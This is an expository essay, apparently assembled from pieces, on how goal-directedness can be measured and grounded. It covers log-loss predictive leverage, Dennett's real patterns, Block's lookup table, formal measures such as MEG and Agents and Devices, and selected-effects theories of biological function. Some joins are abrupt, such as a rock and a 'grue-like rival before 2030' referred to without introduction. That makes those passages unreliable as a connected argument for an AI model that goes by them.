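We can measure predictive leverage in bits. Suppose a room has a thermostat, and we read the room's temperature 100 times and sort the readings into eight bins. After ten readings, we hypothesize that the thermostat holds the room in the 20-degree bin. For each later reading, we give that bin a probability of 0.9 and each of the other seven bins a probability of 1/70.

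To score a prediction, we use the log loss, which is log₂(1 ÷ p) for each reading, where p is the probability we gave to the bin it fell in. Lower scores are better. If 81 of the next 90 readings fall in the 20-degree bin, the total is

81 × log₂(1 ÷ 0.9) + 9 × log₂ 70 ≈ 12 + 55 = 67 bits.

Someone who thinks all eight bins are equally likely loses 3 bits on each reading, or 270 bits in all, so the target saves about 200 bits. Choosing the target after seeing ten readings is worth just 3 bits, because there were only eight bins to choose from.

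An indicator for the first ten readings, in order, ranks every continuation equally, so our guess about the other 90 is still uniform and the loss stays at 270 bits. If we write an indicator for all 100 after the last reading, it will fit perfectly, but listing the last 90 readings takes 270 bits.

The hypothesis about the thermostat could also have failed. If the thermostat were broken and the temperature were equally likely to be in any bin, the hypothesis would have had an expected loss of about 484 bits, far more than a uniform guess. It does better than the uniform guess only if at least 48 of the 90 readings fall in the 20-degree bin.

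But the rock would do even better than the thermostat. Suppose we divide the hillside into eight sections, record the rock's section 100 times, and hypothesize after ten readings that it wants to stay where it is. If we again give the predicted outcome a probability of 0.9 and the rock never moves, we lose only 14 bits on the last 90 readings. A uniform guess is too weak a baseline, because we expect rocks to stay where they are without assuming that they want to. We could also have predicted the room's temperature just as well by assuming that it would stay the same. The 200 bits show that the temperature is regular, but not that we need a target to predict it.

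We can test whether the target helps us predict the temperature by opening a window on a cold day. Someone who ignores the thermostat might give a probability of 0.9 to the coldest bin and 1/70 to each of the others, while we still give 0.9 to the 20-degree bin. If nine of the next ten readings are in the 20-degree bin and one is in the coldest, our total log loss is 7.5 bits and theirs is 55.3. Assigning a target to the rock gives us no such advantage. If somebody kicks it down the hill, it will stay wherever it lands, and the hypothesis that it wants to be in its old section will predict its position badly.

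Even this test can't separate the steady target from its grue-like rival before 2030.

### Bars and noise

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) asks when a pattern is really in the data and not supplied by the observer. He printed six pictures, each with ten rows of 90 dots. Every row alternated ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, which made five black bars. He added random noise, from very little in one picture to enough in another to hide the bars completely.

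Sending one of these pictures dot by dot takes 900 bits. If nine dots are wrong, we can describe the bars and list the exceptions, which takes about 70 bits plus a short description of the bars. If 225 dots are wrong, the list takes about 725 bits, so this method is still slightly shorter. If half the dots are wrong, the list takes about 895 bits, and adding the description of the bars removes any saving. Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot record, even if nobody has found that description.

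We could try to shorten the message by giving each picture a name, such as D, and sending that one letter. Dennett answers in a footnote that a system of names has to work for every possible picture. There are 2⁹⁰⁰ of them, so the longest name needs 900 bits. An indicator function likewise looks short only if we don't count the bits needed to pick out one history from all the others.

The log loss measures the same kind of saving. If the recipient shared our hypothesis about the thermostat, we could use a suitable code to send the 90 temperature readings in about 67 bits instead of 270.

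### Useful to whom?

An engineer who understands how the thermostat works doesn't need to attribute a goal to it. If having a goal just means that the intentional stance is useful, the thermostat seems to have a goal for its owner but not for the engineer. Dennett agrees that the stance is only a convenient aid when applied to simple thermostats, but he rejects the idea that something could be a believer for one observer and not for a cleverer one. He says we are free to adopt the stance or not, but how well it works is "perfectly objective".

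He supports this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off. If exactly two of a cell's eight neighbors are on, the cell stays as it is at the next step. If exactly three are on, it will be on, and otherwise it will be off. These rules let us calculate the whole future of the grid from its present state. In principle, someone could build a computer on the grid and program it to play chess. To predict its next move from the rules, we might have to follow a few trillion cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. Even though we know all the physics of this world, knowing that the computer plays chess saves us a huge amount of work, because we can just look for a good move.

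Dennett argues that even Martians who could instantly calculate the path of every particle would miss something real if they didn't notice that a stockbroker could have placed the same order with countless different finger movements.

His reply works best if we state which predictions we are comparing. We predict the readings better by assuming a target of 20 degrees than by ignoring the thermostat, and this is an objective fact that the engineer can check too. But the target adds little or nothing to the predictions of the engineer's own model. The claim "the thermostat has a goal" is therefore incomplete unless we specify which other prediction we are comparing against.

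### Two interpretations of Ella

Different people may find different patterns in the same behavior, so perhaps goals are still just interpretations. Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, betting on the next item in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern that is often wrong. Brown finds some order in what Jones dismisses as noise, so he makes fewer mistakes but has to do more work. Jones may get just as rich by making more bets. If both win money over the long run, both patterns are real.

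Brown and Jones might also disagree about what a woman called Ella believes and wants. Brown's account may correctly predict a choice that Jones's gets wrong, while Jones's does better on another occasion. Each counts his own failures as noise. Dennett accepts that there may be no further fact about who is right. McAllister raises a related problem about scientific data. The data also contain many patterns, so scientists need a way to tell which ones are evidence of a phenomenon in the world.

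This concession doesn't make every interpretation equally good. If Brown has to invent a new strange belief for Ella each time he loses a bet, he isn't predicting anything. Dennett makes a similar point about astrology. Its followers also find detailed patterns in events, but he notes that people have got rich from those patterns only by selling them to others.

Simple systems leave more room for disagreement. A thermostat's control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if we connected it to different equipment, so nothing inside it determines that its target is a temperature. Dennett imagines giving the thermostat eyes to spot shivering people, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy its own fuel. As we add such connections, fewer other interpretations would work. He thinks radically different but equally good interpretations of a human being are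 hardly worth worrying about in practice.

### A very large table

Block argues in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that two systems could behave identically in every possible situation and yet only one of them be intelligent, because intelligence also depends on how a system processes information. He doesn't require a system to work the way people do. If we met Martians who behaved like us but thought by different methods, he says, it would be chauvinism to deny that they were intelligent.

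One of his examples is a program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitates a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If someone types "My father is afraid of everybody", it may ask what else comes to mind when they think of their father. The program fooled people in short conversations, but anyone who set out to test it soon discovered its limits. The program is not much of a problem for the predictive reply, since treating it as a thoughtful psychiatrist soon leads to bad predictions.

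A harder case is a machine that looks up a sensible answer to anything a person might type. Similarly, we can imagine a chess machine that looks up its moves instead of evaluating positions. Its table has a strong reply to every sequence of moves its opponent might make. Assuming that the machine wants to win would predict its results as well as the same assumption predicts Kasparov's. If prediction is all that matters, the machine has the same goal as he does.

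Dennett explains in "True Believers" why we are unlikely to meet such a machine, though he doesn't discuss the machine itself. Small increases in what a system has to deal with tend to make its internal workings vastly more complicated. The chess table would be far too big to build, as would a table that lists an arbitrary action for every possible history. The brain is finite, compact and quick, so it must use something more efficient than a table.

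That is a good reason to expect that real chess players don't work like the table, but it doesn't settle whether the table would have a goal if someone built it. *Behaviorism and psychologism* challenges Block in a different way, arguing that his machine's linguistic behavior, rather than its internal processing, shows that it lacks intelligence.

We can answer the triviality objection without settling this dispute. Even if the table isn't intelligent, the claim that it tends to win at chess is informative, because a table filled with random legal moves would lose nearly every game to a competent player. A person who denies that the table itself has a goal can still ask how it came to contain so many good moves.

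## Formal measures of goal-directedness

Since 2018, several research groups have proposed formulas that score how goal-directed a system is, based on Dennett's idea that we should attribute a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict its behavior. Each formula compares the system's behavior with a list of candidate goals. We can test a formula by adding the system's own indicator utility function to the list. If every system can then get a top score, the formula, like the word "optimizes" on its own, fails to distinguish goal-directed systems from other physical processes.

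### Agents against devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compare two ways of predicting the same behavior. A device is a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs, such as "if there is a wall in front, turn right". An agent is a utility function together with a policy that usually takes the best action according to that function. A system can count as an agent even if it only reacts. For example, AlphaGo's policy network can play Go well without looking ahead, and "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights. A falling stone is better described as a device, because a wish to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola.

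The observer starts with even odds. Let D be the probability that the devices gave to the observed actions, averaged over all devices with some weighting, and let A be the corresponding average for the agents. Then by Bayes' theorem

P(agent | behavior) = A ÷ (A + D).

In the experiments, a triangle moves around a grid that contains walls and four colored balloons. A device's move depends only on what is in front of it and which way it last moved. This gives 24 situations with four possible moves in each, and so about 280 trillion deterministic devices. There are only four goals, one for each balloon. Both hypotheses allow for some random moves.

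When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 that it was an agent. When it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, which was 36 steps away, the odds that it was an agent were nearly 100,000 to 1, because even an inefficient route to such a remote place is hard to explain as a reaction to walls. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were over 200 million to 1 that it was a device. A triangle that switched to a different balloon halfway looked like a device until agents were allowed to change goals.

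These odds only compare the two hypotheses, and both may predict poorly. When the triangle moved at random for 100 steps, it was classified as a device with probability 0.92. But the device hypothesis had a log loss of 204 bits and the agent hypothesis 208, both worse than the 200 bits of a uniform guess. A triangle that followed the walls was also classified as a device. It could be described as an agent with the goal of avoiding walls, but that goal wasn't on the list.

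The indicator can't defeat this version because the list contains only balloons. Suppose we add an indicator for every possible sequence of 25 moves. There are 4²⁵ of them, so picking out the right one takes 50 bits if we weight them equally. The devices predicted the running in circles with a loss of 26 bits, so they would still do much better.

Orseau and colleagues also describe a general version in which any program can be a device or a utility function, with weight 2^(−ℓ) for a program of ℓ bits. We can turn any device into an indicator by adding a short instruction to its program, such as "give 1 for doing what this program does, and 0 for anything else". If the instruction takes 40 bits, the indicator predicts the same actions as the device but starts with about a trillionth of its weight. That is too little to make the device look like an agent, but it keeps the odds in favor of the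 device hypothesis from rising much above a trillion to one. The agent hypothesis has a similar limit, because a single planning program can turn any utility function into a device. However long we watch, the odds stay roughly within bounds that depend on the programming language.

One remedy is to penalize devices for computing time, so that a device running the planning program gets a large penalty. But then devices may be penalized for their computations while agents are not penalized for planning, and Orseau and colleagues warn that "everything may look like an agent". They suggest increasing the penalty on agents too, for example by giving a utility function of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−2ℓ). Replacing the factor of 2 in the exponent with another number would change which systems count as agents.

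### A mouse and some cheese

*Measuring Goal-Directedness*, by Matt MacDermott and three colleagues, compares a goal with random guessing instead of with devices. Its measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. We start with a utility function U and ask how a system that pursued U with some degree of competence would behave. For each average utility that some policy can achieve, we take the most random policy that achieves it, so that we assume nothing about the system beyond how well it does. If π is the system's actual policy and π′ is one of these model policies, then

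MEG(π) = maximum over π′ of E[sum of (log π′(a | s) − log(1/n))].

The sum covers all the system's decisions. In each one, s is what the system observes, a is the action it takes and n is the number of actions available. The expectation is over the system's actual behavior. MEG therefore measures how much U helps predict the system's actions, compared with a uniform guess.

In the paper's example, a mouse stands in the middle of a row. The cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse sees where it is and moves toward it with probability 0.8. The utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. For a single decision like this, the model policies have the form

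π′(a | s) = e^(βu(a, s)) ÷ (sum of e^(βu(b, s)) over all actions b),

where u(a, s) is the expected utility of action a, and β measures competence. At β = 0 the model mouse moves at random, and as β grows it gets the cheese more and more reliably. The best fit is β = 0.69, which gives the right direction a probability of 0.8. The score in bits is

0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 + 1 = 0.28.

A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 1 bit, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because β can be negative. This makes some sense, since always missing the cheese is no more likely to be an accident than always getting it, but we can put a minus sign on the score to distinguish the two.

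The score doesn't change if we double all the utilities or add a constant to them. If β were fixed at 1, the model would give the right direction a probability of 0.88 with utilities of 1 and −1, but 0.98 with utilities of 2 and −2, although both describe the same preferences. MEG is never negative, and its maximum is the sum of log n over all decisions, which a policy reaches if it is uniquely optimal for U. If nothing the system does affects U, the score is zero, because every policy gets the same average utility and the only model policy is a uniform guess.

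If we don't know the utility function, we can score the system against a class of them and keep the highest score. The class may contain every function of some target variables. If the only target variable is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively three functions to try: liking the cheese, disliking it and not caring. The paper also proves that if an agent's actions affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, its score for tomorrow is at least as high as its score for next week. So we don't need to look far ahead to find evidence of a long-term goal.

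When a system makes many decisions, the model policy has to take later ones into account. The algorithm starts with the last decision and works backward, using

Q(a, s) = E[U now + (1/β) log(sum of e^(βQ(b, s′)) over all later actions b)],

where s′ is the next state, and Q replaces u in the model policy. It then compares the utility that the real system earns with the utility that the model earns. If the real system earns more, the algorithm raises β, and if it earns less, it lowers β. Fit has a single peak as β varies, so this procedure finds it. When the utility function is unknown, a neural network represents it and the algorithm adjusts the network as well. That search can get stuck, so it only guarantees a lower bound on the score.

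MacDermott and colleagues tested this measure on a grid of 4 by 10 squares. An agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, while a wind sometimes blows it toward a cliff along the top row. It gets 10 points in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. As they raised the share of random choices from 10 to 90 percent, the agent's goal-directedness score for this reward fell from 2.4 to nearly zero. (Scores use natural logarithms, so one unit is about 1.44 bits.) They then enlarged the goal from one square to four, and the optimal policy scored 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. The scores mostly fell, because more policies do well when the goal is easy to reach, but MacDermott and colleagues don't explain the rise at the end.

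The scores against the neural network's class of utility functions were quite different. For the larger goals they stayed between 32 and 35, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and so looked as if those were its only goals. When the agent chose at random 10 percent of the time, a utility function fitted to its behavior afterwards scored 26.1, more than ten times the 2.4 scored by the true reward, which the environment actually used. The true reward may have fitted badly because the model policy assumes that an agent makes mistakes less often when they lose more reward, and this agent didn't.

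### Letting the indicator in

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) fails the indicator test if the class of utility functions is unrestricted. Every deterministic policy is uniquely optimal for some indicator function, so it gets the highest possible score. A robot that twitches left or right three times, always in the same sequence, scores log₂ 2 + log₂ 2 + log₂ 2 = 3 bits, whatever the sequence is.

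A robot that really flips coins scores 0 bits for any utility function, but we may have to estimate the score from recordings. With a single recording, LRR, the estimate is the full 3 bits if the class of utility functions includes the indicator of LRR. With 100 recordings of the coin-flipping robot, the best function of its twitches would score only about 0.05 bits on average. More data lowers the estimate for this robot, but not for one that always produces LRR.

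*Measuring Goal-Directedness* acknowledges this problem and avoids it by choosing target variables that leave out the system's own actions. Suppose a mouse always goes left. If the target is the direction it moves in, the mouse scores 1 bit. If the target is the cheese, the mouse scores 0, because it gets the cheese half the time, as a random mouse would. The paper says that, for the same reason, measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it writes wouldn't be very informative.

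The score for the robot that moves back and forth between a kitchen and a hall depends heavily on the choice of target variables. Suppose the robot starts in the kitchen and moves ten times. It is in the hall after five moves and in the kitchen after the other five, which is also the average for a robot that flips a coin to decide whether to stay or move. So if utility depends only on the room, the score is 0. If utility can depend on the action, the score is 10 bits. The score is also 10 bits if utility depends on the room and the step number, because the robot's actions can be inferred from the sequence of rooms. Leaving out the actions therefore helps only if they can't be inferred from the target variables.

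A narrow target has the opposite risk of missing a real goal. A mouse that always goes left might want to be in the left corner, and we would miss this if we looked only at the cheese. The paper therefore treats a low score only as a lack of evidence for a goal, because we may have looked at the wrong variables. It also mentions penalizing complicated utility functions as another way to keep indicators out.

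### Counting reward functions

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, ask how many reward functions favor a policy, instead of looking for the one that fits best. They draw a reward function at random, find a policy that is optimal or nearly optimal for it, and compare how often this produces a given policy with how often a random choice of policy would:

G(π) = P(π | random reward) ÷ P(π | random policy).

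The robot in the two rooms has four deterministic stationary policies, so a random choice picks each with probability 1/4. If we draw a reward for each room at random, each room has the higher reward in half the draws. Going to the kitchen and staying there therefore scores (1/2) ÷ (1/4) = 2, and so does going to the hall and staying there. Moving back and forth scores 0. Adding that policy's indicator to the possible rewards doesn't change these scores, because we will almost never draw it.

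However, the score depends on how we draw the rewards. Suppose we draw a separate reward for each of the four possible steps (staying in the kitchen, staying in the hall, and moving in either direction), and rewards in the distant future count almost as much as present ones. Settling in one room then scores about 1.42 and moving back and forth scores about 1.17, so the same robot now looks somewhat goal-directed.

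To favor simple explanations, Xu and Rivera also sampled sparse rewards, which are zero for most states or steps. They trained a classifier to distinguish optimal policies from random ones in 10,000 random environments with ten states each. The most useful clue was whether the policy stayed in the same state forever, which optimal policies did less often than random ones. The classifier did not distinguish well between policies for sparse rewards and policies for dense ones.

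They had more success with the language model Llama 2. They trained some copies on math problems by grading every token (a word or part of a word), and others by grading just one random token in each answer. A classifier given the models' internal activations could tell the two kinds apart, even when it had been trained on a different set of math problems, and it placed models graded on ten tokens in between. This is evidence that the way people grade a model leaves traces inside it. The experiment doesn't test whether a model graded on fewer tokens is more goal-directed.

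Xu and Rivera also describe a measure by Vanessa Kosoy. For each utility function, we find the length of the shortest program that does at least as well by that function as the system does, then subtract the length of the utility function and the beliefs that go with it. The system's score is the largest difference, so it is high if the system's goal is easy to state and hard to achieve. For the indicator, the difference is close to zero, because only the system's own policy does as well by it, and writing the indicator takes about as many bits as writing that policy.

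But Xu and Rivera's version of the measure ignores how long a program takes to run. A short program that tries every line of play to the end of the game would do at least as well as any chess player, so even Kasparov would get a low score. The same is true of any task where exhaustive search is possible in principle. The planning program in "Agents and Devices" raises the same problem, and in both cases we would have to penalize computing time.

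### No cheese, a stone and a black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their objections are intended counterexamples to MEG. In the first, the grid contains no cheese, so every way of moving is equally good for getting cheese. They conclude that any agent is goal-directed toward anything it can't influence.

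But MEG gives this mouse a score of zero. Rajcic and Søgaard answer that no behavior can score above zero in this setting, so all behaviors are equally goal-directed. They are equal only because, by this measure, none is goal-directed at all.

They then replace the mouse with a stone that wants cheese but can't move. They accept that the result about systems without influence may already cover this case. The stone could score above zero only if we treated staying put as a choice.

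In the best of these cases, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls in whichever way it goes. The mouse scores zero if the target is whether it ends up in the black hole, but it can score up to 1 bit if the target includes the side from which it falls in. Rajcic and Søgaard rightly say that the answer depends on how we describe the situation, and "Measuring Goal-Directedness" lists the choice of variables among its limitations.

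Their broader objection is that goals have no definite level of detail. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese or just something to eat. We can rule out some of these by replacing the cheese with an olive, but we can always add another condition that we haven't tested, as with grue. They also describe two mice competing for the same cheese, where each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do. MEG assumes a single agent, and they argue that modeling how the mice reason about each other quickly becomes too much to compute. If we know how the second mouse behaves, though, we can treat it as part of the first one's surroundings and score the first mouse as before.

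Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the system doesn't remove these difficulties. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode their goals directly. This seems too strong, because we could probably identify the task by running a network on examples of both and seeing which it got right. If so, the weights contain the information, and the classifiers failed to extract it.

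*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives a relatively favourable account of a measure that Everitt and colleagues proposed in 2025. The measure first tests what an agent can do, then how far it uses those abilities for a given task. A model may be able to do every part of a job and still not finish it. According to the paper, Everitt's group found that goal-directedness in this sense differs measurably from performance.

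Rajcic and Søgaard still accept that the measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions, and they recommend observing how goal-directed behavior arises in multi-agent simulations. *The Veto Variable* (2026) similarly defends the measures, saying that they make the interpretation explicit. It says a high score shows that behavior fits some objective, but doesn't show that the objective belongs to the system.

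### Goals that count as meaningful

Abel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in "Agency Is Frame-Dependent". They treat the principle that separates meaningful goals from meaningless ones as part of the reference frame. We commit to such a principle, for example Occam's razor, maximum entropy or Dennett's predictive usefulness, before we measure anything.

Suppose their broken thermostat, which sets the room to 20 degrees whatever happens, could have chosen any of eight temperatures. If the target is the room's temperature, the thermostat gets the highest MEG score possible with eight options, 3 bits per decision. Anyone who thinks a broken thermostat has no goal needs a further principle to exclude it.

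One candidate criterion is that an agent would act differently if its actions had different consequences. The LessWrong post *Discovering Agents* gives the example of a rock that happens to be the best size for reducing the flow of water through a pipe. The rock isn't an agent, because its size wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. The broken thermostat and a working one both fail this test too. If somebody replaced the heater with a cooler, the working thermostat would still turn it on whenever the room was cold. According to *Discovering Agents*, the thermostat counts as an agent only together with the process that created it, since its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler.

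This definition also requires us to decide which variables describe mechanisms that might change, such as what the heater does, and which describe ordinary events, such as today's temperature. MacDermott and colleagues show that the same mouse counts as an agent only when we label some variables as mechanisms.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, accept the triviality result and study what follows from it. They pair a system with an imagined world in which an event called success may occur at each step. The system counts as rational if it maximizes the probability that success occurs at least once. The imagined world doesn't have to resemble the real one, since it represents what the system supposedly believes as well as what it wants. Every system is rational in some imagined world, such as one where success is impossible whatever the system does.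 They also prove that a policy is uniquely optimal in some imagined world if and only if it never randomizes.

We can construct such a world for the robot that produces LRR. Let its first twitch bring success with probability 1/2 if it goes left. If that twitch was correct, the second brings success with probability 1/4 if it goes right, and if both were correct, the third does so with probability 1/8 if it goes right. Producing LRR succeeds with probability

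1 − (1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8) = 0.67.

LRL succeeds with probability 0.625. Any sequence that starts with LL succeeds with probability 0.5, and any sequence that starts with R never succeeds. This is another form of the indicator, and it combines odd beliefs with odd wants.

The theorem changes for systems with limited abilities. Suppose a driver has to take the second exit from a highway but can't remember whether he has already passed one. If he always exits, he leaves too early, and if he never exits, he misses it. His best policy is to take each exit with probability 1/2, which succeeds a quarter of the time. So a randomizing policy can be uniquely optimal among policies that don't use memory.

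*Formalising the intentional stance 1*, the companion paper, derives an unexpected rule for how such a system's beliefs can change. Someone throwing darts at a target they can't see, who only needs to hit it once, should aim each dart as if all the earlier ones had missed, even though they don't know that they did. If an earlier dart has already hit, it doesn't matter where the next one goes. We can always interpret an unlimited reasoner as updating its beliefs in this way.

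McGregor and colleagues doubt that we can separate agents from non-agents just by observing what they do. *Agents and Devices* avoids this difficulty by starting with separate lists of agents and devices, so its method shows only which list better predicts a system's behaviour. Experiments can do more than observation, but they need assumptions too. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* notes that experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the observer sees everything and can design new environments, and if the agent pursues its goal perfectly in all of them.

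### What each measure takes as given

Recent work hasn't removed the need for such choices. *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (2026) scores a system by its distance from an ideal agent that balances curiosity with influence over its surroundings. Adding an indicator can't raise that score, because the ideal is fixed, but using the score requires accepting that ideal. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, still treats finding precise definitions of "goal" and "belief" as an open problem.

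| Measure | What the system's own indicator does | What we have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Agents against devices | Limits how far the device hypothesis can win, if every program is allowed | Both lists, their weights and the starting odds |
| MEG | Gives any policy that never randomizes the top score, if the targets reveal its actions | The decisions, the options and the target variables |
| Xu and Rivera's ratio | Nothing | The ways of drawing rewards and policies at random |
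| Kosoy's measure | Almost nothing | A programming language and a charge for computing time |
| Adapting to new consequences | Nothing, since no utility function is fitted | The variables and which of them are mechanisms |
| Imagined worlds | Makes any policy that never randomizes uniquely optimal | A standard of rationality and any limits on the system |

We can make most of these choices before we watch the system, and the score is then ordinary evidence. If we try 16 lists of target variables on the same recordings and report only the highest score, up to 4 bits of that score may come from our search.

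## Fixing the target by selection or training

Each of these measures requires somebody to choose the candidate goals, the variables or the programming language. Another response to the triviality objection is that a system's target depends on the process that made the system the way it is. If a lookup table for chess contains a strong reply to every move, somebody or something must have put in the good moves and left out the bad ones. On this view, the target is a fact about the past, so observers can't choose it and may be wrong about it.

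### Why animals have hearts

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Hearts are for pumping, even though doctors find the noise useful. The selected-effects theory explains this by the history of earlier hearts. Animals whose hearts pumped well left more descendants, which is partly why animals have hearts now. The noise didn't help them reproduce, so it is a side effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), theories of this kind dominate philosophers' discussions of biological functions that can go wrong.

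In 1973, the philosopher Larry Wright proposed an early version, in which the function of X is Z if Z results from X being there and X is there because it does Z. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a case that he later conceded was a problem. A man grips an electrified pole, and the current keeps him from letting go. His grip conducts the current, and the current maintains his grip, so the formula implies that the function of his grip is to conduct electricity. Wright then added that the effect must be good, which for natural selection means adaptive.

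Ruth Millikan (1984) and Karen Neander (1991) relied on selection. Neander defined the function of a body part as whatever parts of that type did that helped the organism's ancestors pass on their genes and so caused natural selection to favor the genes for the part. Some later versions count only recent selection, so penguins' flippers don't have the function of flight even though penguins descend from birds that flew.

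Because functions depend on the past, a damaged heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping. Such failures are impossible under an indicator utility function. If the thermostat's makers chose its design because it keeps rooms at 20 degrees, the theory also gives us a reason to call it a malfunction when the thermostat catches fire at minus 40 degrees.

The theory also excludes most post-hoc targets. When the twitching robot produces LRR, that sequence isn't its function unless some process kept the robot, or others like it, because they produced LRR. If a factory scrapped every model that didn't produce LRR, a robot of the surviving model would be malfunctioning when it produced LRL. An exact history of the world can never be a function in this sense, because it happens only once and nothing earlier can have survived by bringing it about.

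We still have to find out how selection worked in the past, and biologists who guess at it from present traits can end up with just-so stories. But such a story is false if selection didn't work the way it describes.

### Rocks that outlast other rocks

The philosopher Justin Garson thinks the traditional theory is too narrow because it covers only things that reproduce or that somebody copies. Neurons don't reproduce, but some last longer than others because of what they do. An infant may learn that a piercing cry brings its father more reliably than a quiet one. Garson therefore defines a function as an activity that caused a trait to reproduce more, or last longer, than its alternatives in a population.

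Some rocks meet this condition. Soft rocks on a beach wear away and hard ones remain, so it seems that hardness has the function of resisting erosion and that any rock that wears away has malfunctioned. Garson first replied that the rocks aren't a population, because they don't affect each other's chances of lasting. Neander then suggested a pile of rocks that grind against one another in the waves. Garson answered that each rock in the pile affects only its neighbors, while members of a population interact with many others. His critics then gave the examples of a landslide and a rock tumbler, where all the rocks collide.

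Garson now requires the members of a population to affect each other by using a common resource, as animals do when they drink from the same pool. Rocks in a tumbler don't use a common resource. But suppose that flat pebbles slip into cracks in a sea wall, where the waves can't reach them, and that each pebble in a crack keeps another out. Flat pebbles then outlast round ones by using a limited resource, so Garson's definition seems to give their flatness a function.

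Limiting the theory again to things that reproduce wouldn't remove every such case. Mark Bedau argued that clay crystals could undergo a form of natural selection, and Kenneth Schaffner imagined a machine that happens to copy smooth ball bearings more often than rough ones. The theory may therefore give functions to a few things that biologists would leave out, but it doesn't give them to everything. The rock on the hillside doesn't have the function of staying exactly where it is, because no process kept it over other rocks for doing so.

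### Small balls that happen to be green

Selection can favor only one of two properties even when they always occur together in the things that survive. *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (Sober 2010) illustrates this with a toy that Sober first used as an example in 1984. The toy contains large red balls, medium yellow ones and small green ones, along with several disks whose holes get smaller toward the bottom. When a child shakes it, only the green balls reach the bottom, because they are small.

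Sober calls this selection *of* green balls but selection *for* being small. There is selection of a property if the things that have it do better on average, and selection for a property if having it causes them to do better. We can check which property matters by painting a small ball red and a large one green. Only the small red ball will fall through.

Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini denied that natural selection could make this distinction. In *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), they considered a population in which the animals with hearts are exactly the animals that make thumping noises. If there was selection for pumping and not for thumping, then pumping would have spread, and thumping would not, if some animals had had only one of the two traits. But no animal did, and natural selection has no mind to consider the possibility. They concluded that only laws about which traits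 selection favors could ground the distinction, and they thought no such laws existed, because a trait that helps in one setting harms in another.

Sober replied that this is the ordinary distinction between cause and correlation, which his opponents accept elsewhere. They agree that we can find out whether whiskey or ice makes people drunk by serving each without the other. Biologists can likewise ask how an animal would fare if its heart pumped silently or thumped without pumping, and they can disable one of two genes that normally occur together. As for laws, the gravitational force on the earth depends on the positions of countless other bodies, but physicists don't conclude that there is no law of gravity. *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober 2008) had already given a general statement about when selection favors equal numbers of sons and daughters.

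Another objection was that the toy's purpose depends on its user. A cook who sifts flour wants the small pieces, while a prospector panning for gold wants the large ones. Sober agreed that he had simply stipulated that the balls should reach the bottom. In natural selection, he said, we don't choose the direction, because there is selection for traits that improve survival and reproduction. We have a good reason to describe it that way, since we want to explain the traits animals have now, which came from the animals that reproduced.

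But manipulation can't separate every pair of properties. Consider the function of pumping blood until 2030 and stopping afterwards. Every heart that helped an animal survive before 2030 did what this function requires, and no experiment before then can separate it from the function of pumping blood. We can reply that the date made no difference to any animal's survival, but only if we already prefer "pumping" to "pumping until 2030" as the description of the cause. This is Goodman's riddle, and history doesn't solve it, although it rules out most gerrymandered targets.

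### What the frog is after

Frogs snap at small, dark, moving things. These are usually flies, but a frog will also snap at a pellet rolled past it. Is the frog trying to catch flies, food, or anything small and dark that moves?

Fodor argued that selection can't settle whether a frog's target is flies or small, dark, moving things if the two are the same where frogs live. A frog that snaps at one also snaps at the other and gets the same benefit. Neander answered that the frog's eyes and brain respond to size, darkness and movement, but not to nutritional value. Selection can't have favored a sensitivity that frogs never had, so on her account the frog's brain represents something small, dark and moving. Millikan looked instead at the part of the frog that uses the signal. In the past, the tongue and its muscles performed their function only when the frog snapped at food, so on her account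 the signal means "frog food".

Millikan and Neander therefore disagree about whether the frog makes a mistake when it snaps at the pellet. On Millikan's account it does, and on Neander's it doesn't. Neander's account still allows frogs to misrepresent what is in front of them. For example, a frog with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, may try to catch an experimenter's hand or its own leg. Other philosophers accept that there is no single right answer for a frog.

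Sober's test doesn't decide the matter, because both properties contributed to the frog's survival. Responding to small dark things helped the frog catch them, and eating them kept it alive. Neander gives a similar example, in which selection favored a new form of hemoglobin in antelopes. The new hemoglobin took up more oxygen, which let the antelopes climb higher, where they found better grass and became healthier. We can name any of these steps as what the hemoglobin is for. The history of selection allows several targets, but it excludes "whatever the frog snaps at", because catching things of no use to frogs never helped any frog survive.

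In 1992 Paul Pietroski imagined a case in which the difference matters more. The kimu are color-blind animals. A mutation lets some of them detect red, which they enjoy, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see red flowers or the sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. A kimu alive today may never have seen a snorf and might not recognize one.

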